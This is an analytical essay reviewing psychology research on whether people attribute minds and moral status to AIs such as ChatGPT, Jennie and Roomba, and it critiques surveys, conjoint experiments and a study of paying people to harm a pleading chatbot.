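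Brake and colleagues suggest that people may not regard ChatGPT as the owner of what it writes, may think that it can't meaningfully give or refuse consent, or may think that plagiarism can't harm it. Research by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom gives the last explanation some support, since people in it thought that robots suffer less than humans from mistreatment and that wronging an AI deserves less punishment. But the plagiarism experiments didn't measure how participants saw ChatGPT, so they can't show which explanation is right. Credit for a poem is also only one thing that people might owe an AI, and someone who ignores ChatGPT's wishes about a poem could still object to tormenting a robot.

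Participants disapproved of Emma even when ChatGPT had given permission. Brake and colleagues think this is mostly because she gained a reward she hadn't earned, though some participants may have objected to her using ChatGPT at all. In the fifth experiment, participants judged using ChatGPT's poem with permission to be worse than using a friend's (5.33 against 3.96). Harm to the poem's author can't easily explain that difference. People can evidently think an act toward an AI is wrong without thinking it wrongs the AI.

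### Is the concern really for the robot?

The same possibility makes it harder to interpret participants' support for protecting robots from cruelty, the only right they supported in the survey by Lima and colleagues. The researcher Kate Darling, who proposed this protection, drew on Kant's argument that people who get used to treating animals cruelly may become cruel to other humans. Someone who accepts this reasoning can favour the protection while believing that a robot is just a thing, and the survey did not record participants' reasons.

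The conjoint results fit poorly with another possible explanation, that breaking a robot seems wrong because it usually belongs to somebody. A more complex machine would presumably cost more to replace, yet complexity had one of the smallest effects. An AI that works for a business has an obvious owner, but harming it seemed less wrong to participants than harming a social companion. They may have been thinking of the lonely person who would lose the companion, but few of the 20 people who explained their choices can have had that in mind, since nearly half mentioned features that made the AI seem human.

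Judgments about the harmer's character are harder to rule out as an explanation. A man who beats a robot that cries and tries to cooperate looks crueller than one who smashes a vending machine, even to someone who is sure that neither machine feels anything. Most of the features that made harm seem worse in the conjoint experiment would also make the person doing it look worse.

Some of the other questions come closer to concern for the AI itself. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to damage robots and AIs "without their consent", meaning the machines' consent rather than their owners'. This was one of the six statements in their measure of treating AIs well, and describing Corion as sentient raised agreement with the set in the two larger experiments. A more direct question is whether AIs' feelings are worth as much as human feelings, on which existing AIs averaged 1.92 out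 of 7. That low score is ambiguous, because some participants may have thought that an AI's feelings would count for little, and others that existing AIs have no feelings.

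## What did the review leave open, and what has been found since?

In their abstract, Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks suggested that future research study the latest chatbots and the more advanced AIs that may follow. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how people see chatbots, but the evidence on future AIs is weaker because participants have to imagine them.

### Fourteen AIs beside a rock, an ant and a chimpanzee

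Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks took up the question of current AIs in a 2025 study with Jacy Reese Anthis, which covered 26 AIs and other entities. Each of the 975 participants saw a random 13 of these, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. They answered two questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about each of four qualities: agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. For agency, they rated how far the entity can plan and work toward goals, and how far it can control itself. For experience, they rated how far it can feel pain and how far it can feel pleasure. The moral agency score averaged how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The moral patiency score averaged how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how far it deserves moral concern.

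The table gives the extremes. Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Jennie is a robot puppy built to comfort people, and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Quality | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest non-AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
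| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Participants rated ChatGPT near the middle of the AIs on agency, level with the companion chatbot Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa. Its experience ratings did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive. Roughly 490 people rated each entity, so a meaningful difference would probably have shown up, and it is fair to say that participants saw ChatGPT as having about as much feeling as a rock. Still, they rated it level with a cat on moral agency, and above the inanimate objects but far below an ant on moral patiency.

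According to the study's abstract, participants saw AIs as having agency between that of inanimate objects and ants. This is accurate, but the ratings separated machines from animals less clearly than it suggests. Participants saw more agency in ants than in chickens, and five of the AIs did not differ significantly from the chicken. Cicero also did not differ significantly from a human toddler.

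The Tesla's moral agency score did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee's, but part of it may reflect how much damage a car can do. Only one of the two questions behind the score concerns responsibility. The other asks how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and participants may picture a car running someone over but a Roomba only bumping into a toe. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of possible harm matters. The next highest scores went to the humanoid robot Sophia and the chatbots Wysa and Replika, and they point out that the chatbots could do their users serious psychological harm.

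Participants attributed the most moral patiency to Jennie, Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and the Tesla, all of which have physical bodies. This agrees with the conjoint experiment, in which a human-like body made harming an AI seem worse. Sympathy for the machine seems an odd explanation for the Tesla's high rating, though, and some participants may have been thinking of its passengers.

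Participants responded to short descriptions of the AIs, which partly shaped their answers. They read that Jennie makes realistic facial expressions and sounds, and that Replika offers empathic conversation, whereas ChatGPT answers questions. Many participants were unfamiliar with several of the AIs, and none interacted with one during the study. The sample matched the United States population only on age, sex and ethnicity. The study asked two questions about each quality, which left out issues such as whether an AI that does well deserves praise.

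### What perceived mind leaves unexplained

Ladak and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts how much moral patiency people attribute to an AI from the agency and experience they perceive in it:

predicted moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

For Jennie, the equation predicts 17.17 + 0.20 × 21.85 + 0.43 × 16.87, or about 28.8. Participants gave Jennie 35.92, about 7 points more. For Roomba, the prediction is too high. Roomba's experience score was 4.86, and its agency score was at least 21.85, because no AI scored lower on agency than Jennie. The equation therefore predicts at least 23.6, but participants gave Roomba 18.41.

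So perceived mind accounts for at most about 5 points of the 17.5-point gap between the puppy and the vacuum cleaner. Something else about Jennie makes people think it would be wrong to harm it. Its resemblance to a puppy and the lonely owner it was built to comfort are obvious candidates, but the study can't separate their effects.

The theory has a similar problem with moral agency. Cicero scored highest of all the AIs on agency and about the same as the Tesla on experience, so the theory predicts that people would hold it at least as responsible as the Tesla. But only Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero scored lower than Cicero on moral agency. Perhaps people find it hard to take wrongdoing seriously when the wrongdoer is an AI that plays board games.

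Ladak and colleagues also analysed all 26 entities together and found that the link between perceived mind and moral ratings differs between AIs and the other entities. Each number below is how many points a moral rating rises for each extra point of perceived agency or experience, with the other held constant.

| Link | Other entities | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and moral agency | 0.42 | 0.36 |
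| Experience and moral agency | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Agency and moral patiency | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Experience and moral patiency | 0.43 | 0.52 |

For entities other than AIs, the results for moral agency fit mind perception theory almost perfectly, because perceived experience predicts nothing further once perceived agency is in the analysis. For AIs, the roles of agency and experience are less distinct. Seeing more agency in an AI goes with more concern for it, and this link is about twice as strong as it is for other entities. Ladak and colleagues suggest that experience matters more for AIs because people think AIs lack it.

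The sizes of these links are uncertain, though. When the researchers analysed the AIs alone, the link between experience and moral agency was 0.26 rather than 0.10. Perceived mind explained 18% of the variation in moral patiency among the AIs, compared with 48% across all 26 entities. Some of that drop is probably unavoidable, because no AI averaged above 17 on experience, and ratings that varied so little couldn't explain much of the variation in moral patiency.

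### Do most people think ChatGPT is conscious?

Two American surveys from 2023 seem to contradict each other. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024) reports the nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 10% of respondents said that ChatGPT was sentient, 53% said that it wasn't, and the rest were not sure. The psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people, and two-thirds of them thought that AI tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works.

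Most of the gap comes from the surveys' different answer options. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), and counted anyone who chose 2 or more as attributing some possibility of consciousness. A person who picks 5 probably means "almost certainly not", and would have said "no" or "not sure" in the AIMS survey. If we count the unsure respondents with those who said yes, 47% of the AIMS sample did not rule out that ChatGPT was sentient, and the difference between the surveys shrinks from 57 percentage points to about 20.

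Wording may explain some of the remaining difference. AIMS defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is dimly aware of a conversation but doesn't enjoy or dislike anything should therefore say that it is conscious but not sentient. The samples also differed.

A follow-up gives a better idea of what people mean by "some" consciousness. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 people in the United States. Again, most (57%) chose more than the minimum, but the median answer was only 6 out of 100. The mean was 21.51 because a minority gave much higher ratings. In the university's statement about the first survey, Colombatto said that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public. That is too strong given a median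 of 6, and it would be safer to say that most people don't rule it out.

The same participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59.39 for abilities such as memory, reasoning and communication, and 12.25 for feelings such as fear and pleasure. The score for feelings is in line with the 26-entity study. The score for abilities looks much higher than the agency scores in that study, where no AI scored above 39.42, but Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking about planning and self-control. People seem to think that ChatGPT knows and remembers a great deal without being in control of itself. Malle had warned that treating agency as a single factor hides this distinction.

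It is less clear whether people are becoming readier to see minds in AIs. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Iulia-Maria Comșa of Google DeepMind cites both surveys as signs that they are. AIMS supports this, since mind perception and moral concern rose between 2021 and 2023. But the share of people who attributed no consciousness at all to ChatGPT rose from 33% in Colombatto and Fleming's first survey to 43% in the follow-up 13 months later. The follow-up surveyed different people and included an extra task, so the increase may mean little, but it is certainly not evidence that more people believe ChatGPT is conscious.

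Contact with chatbots may matter more than the passing of time. In the first survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. This is only a correlation, and people who sense a mind in a chatbot may use it more because they enjoy talking to it. An experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite comes closer to showing that contact has an effect, because people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three brief prompts.

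People who see more consciousness in ChatGPT don't defer to it more, however. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then let them change their guess after seeing an answer supposedly from ChatGPT. Participants who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT followed its advice more. Those who saw more consciousness in it followed its advice slightly less, if anything (r = −0.10), although they said they trusted its advice more in general.

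### Paying people to hurt a chatbot

Most of this research consists of ratings, and people's behaviour toward a chatbot can be at odds with how they rate it. In PRISM's podcast *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, describes an experiment he ran with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis. Participants talked with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and able to suffer, then chose in each of three rounds whether to harm it. Harming it earned them an extra five cents and made it plead with them, for example not to torture it. The researchers told participants that experts couldn't rule out real suffering.

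Most participants rated the chatbot's capacity to suffer at or near zero, both before and after. Yet on average they harmed it in only about 1.4 of the three rounds and gave up the money in the others. When asked why, participants usually said that the chatbot probably couldn't suffer but that harming it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it.

This counts against the idea that perceived experience mainly drives moral concern, since these participants perceived almost none and still held back. It also supports the suspicion that some of the concern people show for AIs is about the character of whoever does the harm. But five cents is very little money, and some participants may have wanted only to avoid reading something unpleasant. It seems right to ask, as one of the podcast's hosts did, what would happen for a dollar.

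### Would people see feelings in a far more advanced AI?

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola studied how people see future AIs, using one main experiment and four supplementary ones with 3,455 participants in total. In the main experiment, which Caviola describes in the podcast, more than 1,000 Americans imagined having a video call in the year 2100 with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm, a little shy at first, and talks about her life and dreams. They learned only afterwards that Emma is an AI that nobody could tell from a human. They then rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings.

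By Caviola's approximate figures, the human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little less, the ant perhaps 45 and ChatGPT perhaps 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the story. The second to fifth versions each added something to the one before. The sixth kept the expert agreement and the emotional bond but gave Emma a human past and a biological body instead of a robotic one.

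| What the version added | Emma's average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that Emma has real feelings | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| A robotic body that looks and moves like a human one | Level with the ant |
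| Emma is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips, one by one | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

All of these factors raised the ratings, and the last had the largest effect. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it changes several things at once. In that version, Emma has a human past, a biological body and decades of shared memories, and she confirms at every step of the surgery that she feels the same. Each version also builds on the earlier ones, so the effect of the robot body, for example, was measured on people who had already read about the bond, the experts and the copied brain.

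The averages are surprisingly low. Participants should have answered near 100 if they accepted the story's premise that every philosopher, neuroscientist and AI researcher agrees that Emma definitely has real feelings, and if they trusted those experts. Many evidently didn't believe the premise, or didn't think that experts could know. Real experts are unlikely to be nearly as unanimous, so they may influence people even less outside the laboratory.

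"Comparable to an ant" is also a misleading summary of what people think, because many participants rated the more advanced versions of Emma close to the bottom of the scale and others rated them close to the top. If half of a group answers 5 and half answers 85, the average is 45, but nobody in the group thinks Emma feels about as much as an ant. Ladak and Caviola conclude that the public could become sharply divided as AIs grow more human-like. The spread of ratings is better evidence for that conclusion than the average is for any claim about typical opinion.

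Participants who read a sentence about a year of friendship have not experienced one, and Caviola concedes that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, especially about technology that doesn't exist yet. Their predictions are probably too sceptical, since a few real answers from ChatGPT raised ratings of its mind. But the chatbot in the harm experiment insisted that it was conscious and barely changed anyone's opinion, so familiarity may not make people less sceptical.

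The AIMS survey suggests that moral concern may follow a similar pattern. Ladak and colleagues report that, of the 11 kinds of AI it covered, respondents had the most concern for digital copies of human brains and for human-like robots, and the least for video game characters. People seem to give considerable weight to a human origin or a human form, even when they doubt that the AI has a mind.

### How researchers cite the review

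The review's most substantial use so far has been in its authors' own 2025 study. Ladak and colleagues cite it for the range of ways to measure moral agency and moral patiency, and took from it the dimensions behind their moral questions, such as wrongness and responsibility. They also cite its finding that people attribute more moral agency than moral patiency to AIs, which their new data support. They cite its claim that some influences on these judgments, such as science-fiction fandom, are specific to AIs, but they didn't test this because the study didn't measure fandom.

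Other papers rely on the review less. Pauketat and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments on autonomy and sentience, cite it to show how little research there is on moral consideration of AIs. Pauketat had already worked with Ladak on the AIMS survey, so this view isn't quite independent. Liew and colleagues, who surveyed mostly Malaysian students about chatbots as moral advisers, cite it for the basic account of moral agents and moral patients. A 2024 editorial in a Frontiers journal mentions it in passing, but the reference list gives it the PubMed number of the longer review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff. A database that matches references by that number would credit the wrong article, so citation counts for either review may be slightly off.

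None of these papers challenges the review itself. The findings that most challenge the ideas it draws on come from Ladak and his collaborators. They include Jennie's unexplained 7 points and the finding that some people wouldn't hurt a chatbot for five cents.
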